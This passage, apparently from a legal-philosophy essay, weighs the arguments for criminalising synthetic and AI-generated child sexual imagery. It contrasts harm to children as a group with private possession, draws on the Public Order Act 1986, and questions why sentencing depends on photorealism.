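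In *Virtual Child Pornography* (2002), the philosopher Neil Levy objected that such images make inequality sexually attractive. An IWF analyst made a similar point about people who use AI to produce them, saying the technology deepens their capacity to see children as "abstract playthings". The analyst based this on watching offenders talk to each other, so it is some evidence of their attitudes, but not of whether the images created those attitudes.

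The group argument explains why it might not matter that the child in an image is invented. It fits the distribution of images better than private possession. When thousands of people share pictures that depict children as objects, the pictures may affect how others see children. It is harder to explain how a picture that only its owner sees can lower the standing of children in general.

The Public Order Act 1986 makes a similar distinction. It can be an offence to publish material intended or likely to stir up racial hatred, or to possess it with a view to publication. Keeping a racist drawing with no plan to show it to anyone is not an offence under that Act. If the main reason for banning synthetic images were that they insult a group, we might expect Parliament to have allowed private possession of them too.

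Neither the group argument nor disgust explains why the sentence should depend so much on whether an image looks like a photograph. A defender of the 1978 Act could say that children need more protection than adults because they cannot answer back, and that sexual images of them are worse than other insults. Those are fair moral reasons for a stricter rule, but they apply at least as strongly to an extreme cartoon as to a mildly indecent photorealistic image, and Parliament punishes the cartoon less.
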